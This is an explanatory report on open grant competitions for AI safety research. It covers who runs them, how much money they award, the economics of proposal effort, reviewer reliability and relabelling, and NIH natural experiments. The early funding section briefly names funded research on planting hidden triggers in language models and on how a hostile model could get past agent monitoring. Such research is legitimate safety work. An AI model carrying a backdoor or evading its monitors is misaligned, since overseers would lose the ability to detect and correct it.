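# Open grant competitions for AI safety research and whether they reduce catastrophic risk

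## How open grant competitions work and who runs them in AI safety

In an open grant competition, any eligible researcher may submit a proposal, and reviewers choose which ones to fund. The sponsor first publishes a request for proposals (RFP), which describes the work it wants, who may apply and how much money is available. Much university science is funded this way. Since 2015, foundations, governments and AI companies have also used these competitions to fund outside research on AI safety, hoping that more of this research will make a catastrophe from AI less likely. Nobody has measured the whole chain of effects from a grant to a lower risk.

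### What the sponsors are paying for

AI safety research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to limit the damage when they don't. A large part of it is called alignment. In *Our priority research areas*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and gives grants, reduces alignment to two questions: how to stop an AI system from carrying out dangerous actions even when it tries to, and how to design systems that don't try.

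Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 research areas. In one, researchers plant a hidden trigger in a language model, so that a certain input sets off bad behaviour, and then check whether standard safety training finds or removes it. In another, one team builds the monitoring around an AI agent while a second team looks for ways a hostile model could get past it. Some grants support work outside computer science. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT won a UK grant to apply the theory of incentives to AI, including to study what changes when a designer can choose what a system remembers and forgets.

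Catastrophic risk means the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. People could cause it deliberately by misusing a powerful system, or it could result from an accident or from a misaligned system pursuing goals nobody gave it. In a separate call for work on AI governance, Open Philanthropy said it found outcomes including the permanent disempowerment or extinction of humanity plausible, but acknowledged that the nature and extent of the risks are still debated.

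A good deal of "AI safety" money goes to harms smaller than catastrophe. In *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), the foundation Schmidt Sciences sought ways of testing language models to make them less harmful, less error-prone and harder to misuse. The UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* describes projects to protect systems where AI is spreading, such as financial markets, healthcare and transport. Such work may well be worth paying for, but showing that a better test for errors helps prevent a catastrophe requires a further argument.

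### From the call to the final report

The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* gives the timetable for one open grant competition, the Alignment Project. The Institute opened the round on 30 July 2025 to universities, start-ups, nonprofits and independent teams worldwide. It held a webinar in August and answered questions in a public document so that no applicant got private advice. Applicants had until 10 September to submit an expression of interest, a short form sketching the idea before a full proposal. Reviewers judged these forms on relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use, and whether the team could deliver with the resources it asked for.

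The timetable allowed one week for shortlisting. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the competition received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101. About seven in eight applications were therefore rejected based on the short form alone.

Each shortlisted team then had four weeks to write a full proposal and budget with the help of a "research sponsor", an expert assigned by the Institute. A panel that excluded the sponsors judged the proposals. Sixty projects won, six in ten of those shortlisted and about one in thirteen of all applicants. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and could include cloud computing and experts' time as well as cash.

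Winners sign a standard, non-negotiable agreement and start work within about two weeks. The Institute pays monthly in arrears, against reports on agreed milestones. This arrangement is easier for a university than for a three-person nonprofit with no savings, though the Institute will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases. At the end, the researchers submit an evaluation report, and the team that runs the fund checks it against the outcomes agreed at the start. The procedure does not include a check on whether the project made any AI system safer.

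Other sponsors use different rules. Open Philanthropy asked for only 300 words at the first stage, promised an answer within two weeks, and starred its favourite topics to guide applicants. In a 2026 call shared with Google DeepMind and others, Schmidt Sciences funds large projects one year at a time and makes later years depend on progress. The call's rules, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, also require reviewers to consider whether commercial interests would solve the problem anyway. The UK AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* goes furthest, requiring research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". This is the right condition to set, but every applicant has a reason to claim to meet it.

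### Other ways to pay for the same work

Instead of awarding grants, a sponsor could spend the same money on staff, who can change topic when its needs change and whose work it sees every day. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* mentions more than 100 technical recruits at the Institute, so the British government both hires staff and awards grants.

Core funding pays an organisation's running costs and lets it choose most of its own projects. The largest recent grants have been of this kind. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving; more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab; and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Such grants often start with active grantmaking, in which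 a funder's staff identify a gap and recruit someone to fill it without waiting for applications.

A prize pays for a result after someone has achieved it, so the entrant bears the cost of failing. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the grant platform Manifund keeps up to date, describes a $5–20 million prize from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropy whose original backer is Jaan Tallinn. It will go to whoever initiates safety inspections between frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

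A fellowship funds a person more than a project. Schmidt Sciences (2025) offered 28 scholars a total of more than $18 million through its AI2050 programme. Much of the scholars' work concerns the benefits of AI, and safety is only one of several themes.

Some funds are hard to classify as open competitions. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, takes applications for small grants all year and decides in five days on average. Anyone can apply, but proposals don't compete against each other for a shared deadline. Rolling funds like this are similar enough to competitions to include in the funding totals, though including them makes the open share larger than it would be under a strict definition.

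### The main rounds since 2015

- 2015: the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, held a round for AI safety researchers with two stages and a review panel; Open Philanthropy was its co-funder.
- 2024: the UK government's Systemic Safety Grants gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each, and took applications from universities, businesses and nonprofits in the UK and abroad.
- Late 2024: the AI Safety Fund, with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropies, issued calls on subjects such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 winners, universities and research organisations among them, of more than $5 million.
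- February 2025: Schmidt Sciences announced $10 million for 27 projects, in a programme aimed mainly at academics.
- Spring 2025: Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million, and welcomed anyone from graduate students to founders of new institutes.
- 2025: the UK's Challenge Fund offered universities, research bodies and nonprofits up to £200,000 a project, from a total that Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* puts at £5 million.
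- July 2025: the UK's Alignment Project opened with £15 million and grew to £27 million, with governments, companies and foundations all contributing.
- April 2026: the Survival and Flourishing Fund closed its main yearly round, which led to $63 million in recommended grants to 114 organisations.
- May 2026: Schmidt Sciences closed two calls to researchers worldwide. One, on trustworthy AI, offered up to $5 million or more a project; the other, *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability* (2026), offered $300,000 to $1 million.
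- June 2026: Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million, jointly with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the British research agency ARIA and Google.org. Companies may take part but not lead.
- September 2026: Mercor, an AI company, committed $5 million for institutions in the US and UK.
- Autumn 2026: AI Forge, a programme of the US agencies DARPA and NSF, invited American universities to compete for awards of about $1.5 million each.

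### How much money there is, and how much of it is open

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of only about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017. The table shows Manifund's count of grants by funder for the last two years, excluding government money and AI companies' spending on their own safety staff.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | How firm the figures are |
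|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | 2025 from its public grant lists; 2026 is its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | 2026 is an estimate; no list of its AI grants is public |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | 2025 from a staff member's post; 2026 is an aim since removed from its website |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 2025 from an online forum's page about it; 2026 is its own upper limit, for all its causes |
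| Astralis Foundation | not available | $100m | Its own plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Published totals; they include some non-AI causes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Estimates |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | 2025 published; 2026 is an estimate |
| BlueDot Impact, GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund, Transformative AI Fund | $7m | $33m | 2025 from records; 2026 mostly estimates and extrapolations |

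The rows add up to roughly $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, but some money is counted twice because several of these funders give through one another. The definitions also vary. Coefficient Giving's own 2025 total for technical safety, security and field-building (spending meant to increase the number and skill of people in the field) is $351 million, not $409 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that about 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round went to AI.

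More funding may be coming. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. That projection covers all causes, not just AI safety.

Funders don't publish how much of their money researchers can compete for. If all the 2026 money from Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons and the four small funders in the last row passes through open applications, the open share is $162 million, or about 9% of the total. This likely overstates how much those funders award openly, but it omits Coefficient Giving's remaining open calls, which mostly cover training, events and other field-building and would raise the share by an unknown amount. Still, Coefficient usually finds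 its grants through its own research, and the three core grants to Resolution, Redwood and Epoch alone come to almost $300 million.

Competitions distributed a larger share of philanthropic AI safety money in 2025, mainly because of one call. The same method gives $52 million from the smaller funders, and adding the $40 million that Open Philanthropy planned to spend on its technical call brings the share to about 16%. The call may have paid out much more than planned. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it helped raise technical safety grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. If all $157 million had come through the call, which is surely too high, the share would be about 37%. Open Philanthropy's smaller calls on governance and on capability evaluations would add to either figure. The share was therefore probably between about a sixth and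 a little over a third in 2025, and on present forecasts it will be much smaller in 2026.

### What has to happen for a competition to lower risk

The amount of money awarded is weak evidence of its effect. A competition makes catastrophe less likely only if three things go right, and the available evidence on each is separate.

Whether a grant changes what people work on depends on what they would have done without it. A researcher who moves to a new topic loses time, some use of existing skills and some professional standing, and a grant may or may not be large enough to make up for this. Researchers can instead relabel their work, describing what they would have done anyway in the sponsor's vocabulary, and a reviewer with a 300-word form has little chance of spotting this. The choice of research questions is what matters here, and it can stay the same even if the number of papers rises.

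The quality of the new work is a separate question from its relevance. A careful, much-cited paper on factual errors in chatbots may have no bearing on loss of control, and a paper that directly addresses loss of control may be too weak to rely on.

Uptake means that the people who build, deploy or regulate AI systems use a research result. For the most dangerous systems, those people are mainly at a few frontier developers and the governments that oversee them, and most grant winners work elsewhere. Some of those developers help fund the competitions, which should make it easier for results to reach them, but funding research doesn't oblige a company to adopt it.

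Suppose, for illustration, that a sponsor funds 60 projects and half would have gone ahead anyway. Of the other 30, ten are both sound and relevant to catastrophe, and developers adopt two. Any near-term effect of the competition on catastrophic risk then comes from those two projects. The competition might still be worth the money if one of them prevents a real way for a catastrophe to happen. A sponsor's report of 60 completed projects and many publications would therefore show only a small part of what is needed to judge whether the competition reduced catastrophic risk.

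## What economic theory says for and against competitive grants

Economists have long argued that companies do too little of some kinds of research and that someone else should fund it. The argument fits much of AI safety research, but it doesn't show that a competition is the right way to distribute the money. Economists who have modelled competitions have found several ways in which they waste money.

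### The case for an open call

People can use a public good without leaving less for others, and its producer can't easily stop them from using it. Safety knowledge is often like this. If a frontier developer works out how to catch a model that hides its aims and publishes the method, its rivals can copy it for free. If the method prevents a catastrophe, almost everyone benefits and almost nobody pays the developer. A company that weighs only its own gain will therefore do less of this research than would be best for the world. Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962) made this argument about basic science. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) considers whether the argument is useful for AI, using lessons from climate change, nuclear safety and global health.

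Rivalry between companies may make the shortfall worse. The economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn reached that conclusion from a model of firms racing to develop advanced AI, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

Still, companies do a lot of safety research, and the shortfall is uneven. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six universities, using 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. It found that company research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing before release, and gives less attention to problems that appear once people are using the systems. This isn't surprising, since a model that follows instructions is easier to sell. The public-good argument is strongest for work that no company can profit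 from, such as ways to check that a rival is keeping to a safety agreement. A grant achieves very little if it funds work that a developer would have done a few months later.

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, point out that the argument explains why basic research needs outside money but not why the money should go to universities instead of companies. The case for open competitions therefore needs further reasons.

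One argument for competitive grants is that the funder doesn't know who has the good ideas. When a cryptographer thinks of a better way to monitor AI agents, a foundation's staff don't know about it, because they mostly know people already in the field. The applications to the UK's Alignment Project came from far more institutions than any staff could visit. Proposals also give the funder information about the quality of the ideas, because a strong proposal takes less work to write about a good idea than about a poor one, as *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) assumes in its model.

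Another reason is that funding many small projects suits a field that hasn't agreed on a method. Aghion and colleagues use the standard formula for the chance that at least one of *n* teams succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is each team's chance of success and the teams' chances are independent. If p is 10%, ten teams have a 65% chance of at least one success, and twenty have an 88% chance. But if all the teams rely on the same idea and succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 10% however many there are. A funder therefore gains from spreading its money only if the projects really differ, which is less likely with a narrow request for proposals or a review panel whose members all think alike.

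A public call can also make a subject respectable. A government competition with a budget of millions helps a young academic who wants to study loss of control persuade a hiring committee that this is serious science. Winning helps more, since grants bring prestige inside and outside the research community, according to *Grant writing and grant peer review as questionable research practices*. This benefit is very hard to measure because the call can encourage people who never apply.

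### How far a funder can steer academics

Aghion and colleagues begin by observing that scientists like to choose their own questions and will accept lower pay to do so. They cite work by the economist Scott Stern, who compared job offers made to the same biology PhDs and found that pay was roughly 20–30% lower in jobs that offered this freedom.

In their model, a project has several stages, and each must succeed before the next can begin. Only the last stage produces any value, V. At each stage, one line of work moves the project forward, and it succeeds with probability p. The scientist likes that line of work with probability α and otherwise prefers something else.

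A university pays scientists a basic wage, R, and lets them choose their work, while a firm makes them do the useful work. A scientist who would prefer other work needs z in extra pay to make up for this. Nobody knows in advance which work a scientist will prefer, so the firm must pay R + (1 − α)z, where α is the probability that the scientist prefers the useful work. At the last stage, the firm's expected profit is pV − R − (1 − α)z, and the same project at a university is worth αpV − R. The firm therefore does better whenever pV, the expected value of the useful work, is greater than z.

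One stage earlier, success is worth less than V, because it brings only the chance to try the final stage. The earlier the stage, the less success is worth and the harder it is for the firm's higher wages to pay off. Universities should therefore do the early stages and firms the later ones. In the paper's example, a drug worth $10 billion must pass ten stages. If the chance of passing the last nine is one in a thousand, passing the first is worth about $10 million, and it starts to matter whether a scientist costs $100,000 or $200,000 a year.

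Handing a project to a firm too early can also lower its chance of success. In one of their numerical examples, an eight-stage project has a 7.8% chance if universities do the first three stages before handing it over and a 4.4% chance if they do only the first. The firm's scientists cost more, so it hires fewer of them when the payoff is distant. The example sets academic wages at zero, which favors the universities. University scientists who work on other things may also open up lines of research that a firm would have told them to ignore.

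Much alignment research is early-stage in this sense, since nobody knows how many steps separate a theory of how AI systems form goals from a method that a developer could use. So the model gives some support to funding it at universities. But V in the model is what the firm can earn, and if safety is a public good, the firm earns much less from it than the world gains. Some safety work may therefore be too tedious for academics to choose and not profitable enough for companies. Nonprofit laboratories and government institutes, which can tell their staff what to do and don't need a profit, look better suited to that work than a competition for professors.

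The paper also considers paying academics to do the useful work, which is roughly what an RFP does. If some scientists mind changing direction only a little and others mind a lot, a small bonus persuades the first group at low cost. A bonus large enough to persuade everyone normally costs more than the firm's wages, so it would be cheaper to hire people and direct them. A funder who wants to steer academics should therefore offer a small bonus, expect to move only people who were already close to switching, and use staff for anything that has to get done. How many people are close to switching depends on their switching costs, which economists have measured in other sciences.

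Even a well-judged bonus goes partly to people who didn't need it. Suppose 30% of scientists already prefer the funder's topic, and 40% of the rest would switch to it for a small bonus. With the bonus, 58% work on the topic, but 30 of those 58 would have done so anyway, so just over half the money changes nobody's choice. This also assumes that the funder can see which topic a scientist has really chosen. Aghion and colleagues tie the bonus directly to that choice, which they acknowledge makes the best possible case for incentives.

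### What competing costs the applicants

Writing proposals takes time away from research. Gross and Bergstrom cite a survey in which academics at top US universities spent 19% of their available research time preparing proposals. They use a model to estimate how much of a funding round's benefit this effort uses up.

Each scientist in the model has an idea of some value. The funder can't see that value and can pay for only a certain share of the ideas, so it ranks the proposals by strength. Stronger proposals take more time to write, so each scientist chooses the effort that best balances the chance of winning against the research lost to writing. Writing also sharpens the idea, which makes up for a third of the lost research in the illustrative version.

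If there are enough awards for all the good ideas, researchers who have one can win with a decent proposal and get back to work. When awards are scarce, they have to outdo one another, and the extra effort changes who wins without adding any science. In the extreme case of one award, many applicants and perfectly accurate reviewers, the applicants' combined effort is worth as much as the winning project, so science is no better off than if the funder had kept its money.

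In Gross and Bergstrom's model, the research time that applicants lose grows relative to the research funded as the success rate falls. With their baseline values and perfectly accurate reviewers, the lost time is worth 58% of the funded research if 45% of applicants win and 78% if 15% win. At 7.5%, the overall success rate in the Alignment Project, it is worth 85%. Gross and Bergstrom chose the baseline values for illustration, not from data, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the percentages. Inaccurate reviewers reduce the waste, because applicants gain less from perfecting a proposal when the outcome depends partly on luck.

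Prestige makes things worse in this model because scientists who also want the promotion that comes with a grant work harder on their proposals, yet the same projects win. A round with few awards can then leave science worse off. This result is compatible with the claim that prestige is a benefit of an open call, because Gross and Bergstrom take the set of ideas as fixed, whereas a safety funder hopes prestige will attract people with ideas the field would otherwise not have had. Both effects are probably real, and their relative size likely depends on how many applicants are newcomers.

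The funder's accounts don't include the time applicants spend on proposals. That time takes nothing away from safety research if the applicant would otherwise have been designing computer chips, whereas an application from one of the few experienced alignment researchers uses up the research time that the funder is trying to buy.

### How well reviewers choose

This effort would be easier to justify if reviewers could reliably pick the best proposals. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by reproducing the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. Forty-three reviewers scored and critiqued 25 real applications, producing 83 ratings. The study then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between applications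 and how much from differences between reviewers.

Scores depended more on the reviewer than on the application. The estimated share of variation in scores due to differences between applications was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. Reviewers disagreed about how good an application was, and they also took off different numbers of points for the same number of weaknesses.

Discussion doesn't seem to solve the problem of disagreement among reviewers. In slides presented at the NIH, Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before they met. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels, so an application's rating still depended on which panel reviewed it.

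A serious objection to the figure of zero is that the NIH had already funded all 25 applications, so they were all good and reviewers had only small differences to judge. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) analyzed 2,076 NIH applications of every quality. Differences between applications accounted for 34% of the variation in individual reviewers' scores and 61% of the variation in the average of three reviewers' scores. When the researchers dropped the worst-scored 30% or more, the figure for individual reviewers fell to about zero. This suggests that Pier and colleagues were right about strong applications, but that their result doesn't show that all grant review is arbitrary.

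Newer evidence falls in between. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and reports a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29 for a single reviewer. To reach 0.75, the usual standard for good reliability, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application, but they averaged between three and five. Reviewers chosen for their expertise disagreed about 15% more than the average, perhaps because they saw more to disagree about.

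Reviewers can usually recognise a weak proposal but can't reliably rank the good ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best. AI safety proposals may well be harder to judge than medical ones, since experts disagree about which problems matter for catastrophic risk as well as how to solve them.

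### Lotteries and short forms

If reviewers can only weed out weak proposals, a funder could use a partial lottery, in which reviewers reject the weak proposals and the funder draws lots among the rest. UW–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications* reports that Pier and her co-authors recommended this approach, and the British Academy began using it for its small research grants in 2022, partly to reduce the burden on its assessors.

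Gross and Bergstrom show why a lottery among qualifying applicants could also save effort. Applicants compete for a ticket, which is worth less than a grant, so they put less effort into winning one. Efficiency depends only on the share of applicants who qualify for the draw. A lottery among the top 45% is as efficient as a competition in which 45% win, even if the funder can fund only 15%.

A lottery lowers the average quality of the winners. On the same illustrative numbers, where the best possible idea is worth 1, the average winner is worth 0.81 if the funder picks the top 15% and 0.66 if it draws lots among the top 45%. After subtracting the applicants' lost time, the lottery still gains more per award, 0.28 compared with 0.18.

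This conclusion depends on good ideas being fairly similar in value. In the example, the best idea is worth only four times as much as the worst. If one proposal in a hundred is worth fifty times the others, which is possible in research on preventing catastrophes, a lottery among the top 45% will usually miss it. A competition would do better only if the panel recognised that proposal. *Research Funding*, a 2016 argument for partial lotteries, reports that among NIH grants with scores in the top fifth, review predicted later publications barely better than chance. But publications are a poor measure of a breakthrough, so a funder with strong views about what matters can reasonably hesitate to use a lottery.

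Short first-stage applications are a less radical remedy, and AI safety funders already use them. But they may not reduce effort, because in the contest model effort depends on the value of the prize and the number of awards, whatever the length of the form. Gross and Bergstrom mention two cases that fit this prediction. The US National Science Foundation moved two of its divisions to a two-stage process in 2012, found that it didn't meaningfully reduce the total workload, and dropped it. Australia's medical research council halved the length of its applications in 2014, and researchers then spent more time on them.

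A German experiment got a better result by combining a short form with a lottery. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, studied a programme for new ideas in higher education. In 2024 the programme received 6,033 forms of at most 1,500 characters, roughly the length of the 300-word summaries that Open Philanthropy asked for. It drew 500 of the eligible forms by lot, invited those applicants to submit full proposals, received 461 and funded 152. Applicants and their collaborators spent about 11 hours on each short form and 72 on each full proposal.

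The process cost an estimated 8.4% of the €50 million budget. The researchers calculate that asking for full proposals from the start would have cost 26.3%. That figure relies on what applicants said they would have done, and only 82 answered the survey after the full-proposal stage. The savings came partly from holding the draw before anyone had written a full proposal. When reviewers judge the short forms, as they did for the Alignment Project, applicants still have a reason to polish them, so the savings are probably smaller.

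### Relabelling

Applicants know what they would do without the grant, and the funder doesn't. Economists call this hidden information, and it makes relabelling possible. A team that studies why image classifiers make mistakes can present the same experiments as research on "catastrophic failures of perception". The experiments may be good, but the funder has paid only to have them described differently. Relabelling has turned up in at least one AI safety grant round.

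A proposal can separate committed applicants from opportunistic ones only if it takes the opportunistic ones more effort to write, and using the right vocabulary takes everyone about the same effort. Worse, ranking proposals by strength may favour applicants who relabel existing work as safety research. A half-finished project has pilot results, a working team and a credible timetable because it was going to happen anyway, while someone moving into safety from another field has an idea and no results. A panel told to reward feasibility will tend to prefer the half-finished project, even when every panel member is acting in good faith.

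Funders have some partial remedies:

- They can compare the proposal with the applicant's recent papers and other grant applications. This catches the obvious cases, but a funder who marks people down for continuity will also turn away real specialists in safety.
- They can write a narrow call that ordinary work doesn't fit, for example by naming the threat that the project must address and the test it must pass, and then pay in instalments as the team gets there. The drawback is that narrow calls produce similar projects, and the benefit of many small bets comes from their being different.
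- They can pay for the switch itself, with a year's salary for retraining or a post for an experienced collaborator. Such an offer is worth much less to a team that isn't switching, so the people who accept it are more likely to be the ones the funder wants.
- They can reward finished work, or send staff to look for promising people. Gross and Bergstrom suggest both as ways to save effort on proposals, and both let the funder see more than a promise. They also warn that established researchers may collect most of the money and that newcomers from groups with little standing in science may find it harder to get in.

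Solutions to this problem conflict with solutions to the previous one. Short forms and lotteries save time by making it easier to apply, including for people with no interest in safety.

### One invented round

An example helps in judging which of these problems matters most. All its numbers are invented, although the hours are close to the German figures.

A funder offers ten awards of $300,000, for a total of $3 million. One hundred teams apply, and each spends 70 hours on its proposal. At $75 an hour, their time is worth $525,000. Reviewing the proposals and running the round costs the funder another $175,000. The awards, the applicants' time and the administration add up to $3.7 million.

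Of the ten winners, three are doing relevant safety research that they would have done anyway, three have relabelled other work, and four are doing work that is both new and relevant. Each of those four projects has cost $925,000, about three times the size of the grant, or $794,000 without the applicants' time, which the funder doesn't pay for. This treats the money given to the other six teams as worth nothing, which is a little harsh, because it frees their existing funds for other work, which may occasionally be safety research. On the other hand, the calculation doesn't account for the quality of the four projects or whether a developer ever uses them.

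The table varies two of the inputs, the hours spent on applications and the number of relabelled projects among the winners. In the short-form version, all 100 teams spend 10 hours on a first-stage application and 25 go on to write a full proposal.

| Version of the round (all figures invented) | Total cost | New and relevant projects | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: 3 relabelled | $3.70m | 4 | $925,000 |
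| Short form first, 3 relabelled | $3.38m | 4 | $845,000 |
| Full proposals, 1 relabelled | $3.70m | 6 | $617,000 |
| Full proposals, 5 relabelled | $3.70m | 2 | $1,850,000 |
| Short form first, 4 relabelled | $3.38m | 3 | $1,127,000 |

The short form cuts applicants' hours by 61% but lowers the cost of a new and relevant project by only 9%, because the grants are most of the expense. Cutting the relabelled projects from three to one lowers that cost by a third. If the short form lets through one more relabelled project, as in the last row, the funder is worse off than with full proposals. If the real numbers are similar to these, a safety funder should worry more about whom it picks than about how long the forms are, and should be willing to spend a good deal on checking. Another $300,000 spent on interviews and background checks would pay for itself if it replaced one relabelled project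 with a new and relevant one.

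## What natural experiments in other sciences found

In the invented round, the cost of useful work depended mainly on how many winners did something they wouldn't otherwise have done. Economists have estimated something close to that number in medical research, where the funder keeps records of rejected applicants as well as winners. Their best evidence comes from natural experiments, in which an accident of budgets or rules determines which of two equally good researchers gets money. None of these studies concerns AI, but they are the strongest evidence that grants can change what scientists work on, and one of them estimates what that change cost.

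### The price of a small change of direction

Most NIH grants go to projects that scientists propose themselves. The agency also publishes requests for applications, which set aside money for a named subject and work much like the RFPs in AI safety. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these requests to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change research topics. A typical request sets aside $2–3 million for a fairly narrow topic, such as treatment for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children, according to a post by Myers on a London School of Economics blog.

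If the NIH chose only fashionable subjects, scientists would apply because of the subject, and the estimate would overstate the money's influence. NIH staff told Myers that they mostly write calls to fill "portfolio gaps", meaning areas where the agency had no active grants. Congress also asks for research on particular diseases, but staff usually fold these requests into broader calls. After the Zika outbreak, for example, they included the request for a Zika vaccine in a call covering a long list of dangerous pathogens.

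Myers then needed a measure of how far each scientist was from each call. He used the algorithm behind PubMed's "related articles" feature, which compares the terms in two documents, a and b:

Sim(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b), where w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1/f(j))

Here f(j) is how often term j appears in the whole literature, and λ(j, x) depends on how often the term appears in document x. Two papers score as similar when both use the same rare terms many times. Sharing the term "simian immunodeficiency virus" adds far more to the score than sharing "cell".

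The scores have no natural unit, so the paper's appendix illustrates them with a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. For this scientist, a project one standard deviation closer than the average next project would be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine, and one a standard deviation further away would be a new way to track genetic changes in viruses. Both are still virology, so one standard deviation is a small change in research topic.

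The data covered 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a call. Scientists applied in about 5.5 of every 10,000 pairings, and the great majority of those who applied already worked close to the call's subject. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) estimates that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Money also had an effect, but a much smaller one than similarity.

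A simple comparison of large and small calls understates the pull of money, because scientists expect a large call to attract more rivals. Myers dealt with this in two steps. He first predicted how many scientists would enter each call, given its size and their similarity to it. He then estimated each scientist's decision with the predicted competition included:

chance of applying = a + σ × similarity + φ × money + δ × expected rivals

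Accounting for rivals nearly doubled the estimated effect of money. Even so, in the versions of the model that measure money and similarity in standard deviations, one standard deviation of similarity had the same estimated effect as three to six standard deviations of money.

The ratio between the two effects shows how much more money it takes to move scientists a given distance from their current research. In *The Economics of Science*, lecture slides from a later training course, Myers (2023) puts the elasticity at about 0.1, so a funder who offers 10% more money gets a 1% change of direction. At that rate, a 30% change requires 300% more money, or four times as much. Myers says a scientist would have to expect about $4 million to make a change that large. None of the NIH's common grants is close to that size.

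Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a blog post that reproduces the abstract of an early draft, gives another figure for the price of one standard deviation: a fourfold increase in funds, or "an extra $1 million per year". The published abstract drops the dollar figure and says only that the switching costs are large, but the fourfold ratio remains in the published appendix. The dollar amounts are also roughly compatible, since an extra $1 million a year over a grant of four or five years comes to $4–5 million. However, the draft called the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research quite similar, while the published version suggests that targeted grants may be better.

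The $4 million figure shouldn't be taken too literally, because it extends a line fitted to much smaller sums. It's also an average, and a funder doesn't have to move the average scientist. A call needs a few dozen good applicants, and it gets them from researchers whose work is already close to the topic. Aghion and colleagues' model likewise predicted that small bonuses would bring in people who were already close to switching.

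The price is also measured in expected money, which depends on the odds of winning as well as the size of the award. A funder could quadruple an applicant's expected award by raising the success rate from 10% to 40% without making any grant larger, but this would cost four times as much in total unless fewer people applied.

### What the winners did with the money

Knowing who applies doesn't show whether a grant changes their research, because the applicants whose work is already closest to a call's topic are also the most likely to have done the research anyway. Myers therefore compared winners with losers, using a quirk in the NIH's rules. Panels of scientists score applications by field, but the money comes from institutes organised mostly by disease, each with its own annual budget. One of two equally good applications can therefore be rejected because it went to an institute that was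 short of money.

The comparison covered 29,488 applications to the NIH's open competitions and 4,949 to targeted calls. One standard deviation of this budget luck changed the chance of winning by about 25 percentage points in open competitions and by 17 to 21 points in targeted calls.

Winners of targeted grants published more than equally good applicants who lost, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. This is good evidence that the winners didn't just describe their existing plans in the NIH's vocabulary. If they had, the losers, who had similar plans, would have published on the same subject. The evidence isn't conclusive, because winners also have a reason to write their abstracts in the funder's language, but that wording is less likely to mislead an algorithm that gives weight to rare technical terms than a reviewer reading a short proposal.

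Scientists who failed in a targeted call could revise their applications and send them to the open competition. The estimates therefore measure the effect of winning a targeted grant compared with whatever other funding they could get, which is the comparison a funder should want.

Myers found no loss of productivity when grants directed scientists to topics they didn't choose. His lectures describe targeted grants as producing at least as many publications as open ones, and in the appendix the winners' papers appeared in journals of about the same standing. Targeted awards were larger, by about 8% in a comparison within research areas and by 12–22% when the same scientist won both kinds. Myers interprets this premium as payment for the trouble of switching topics. The published paper concludes that more productive applicants may more than make up for the premium.

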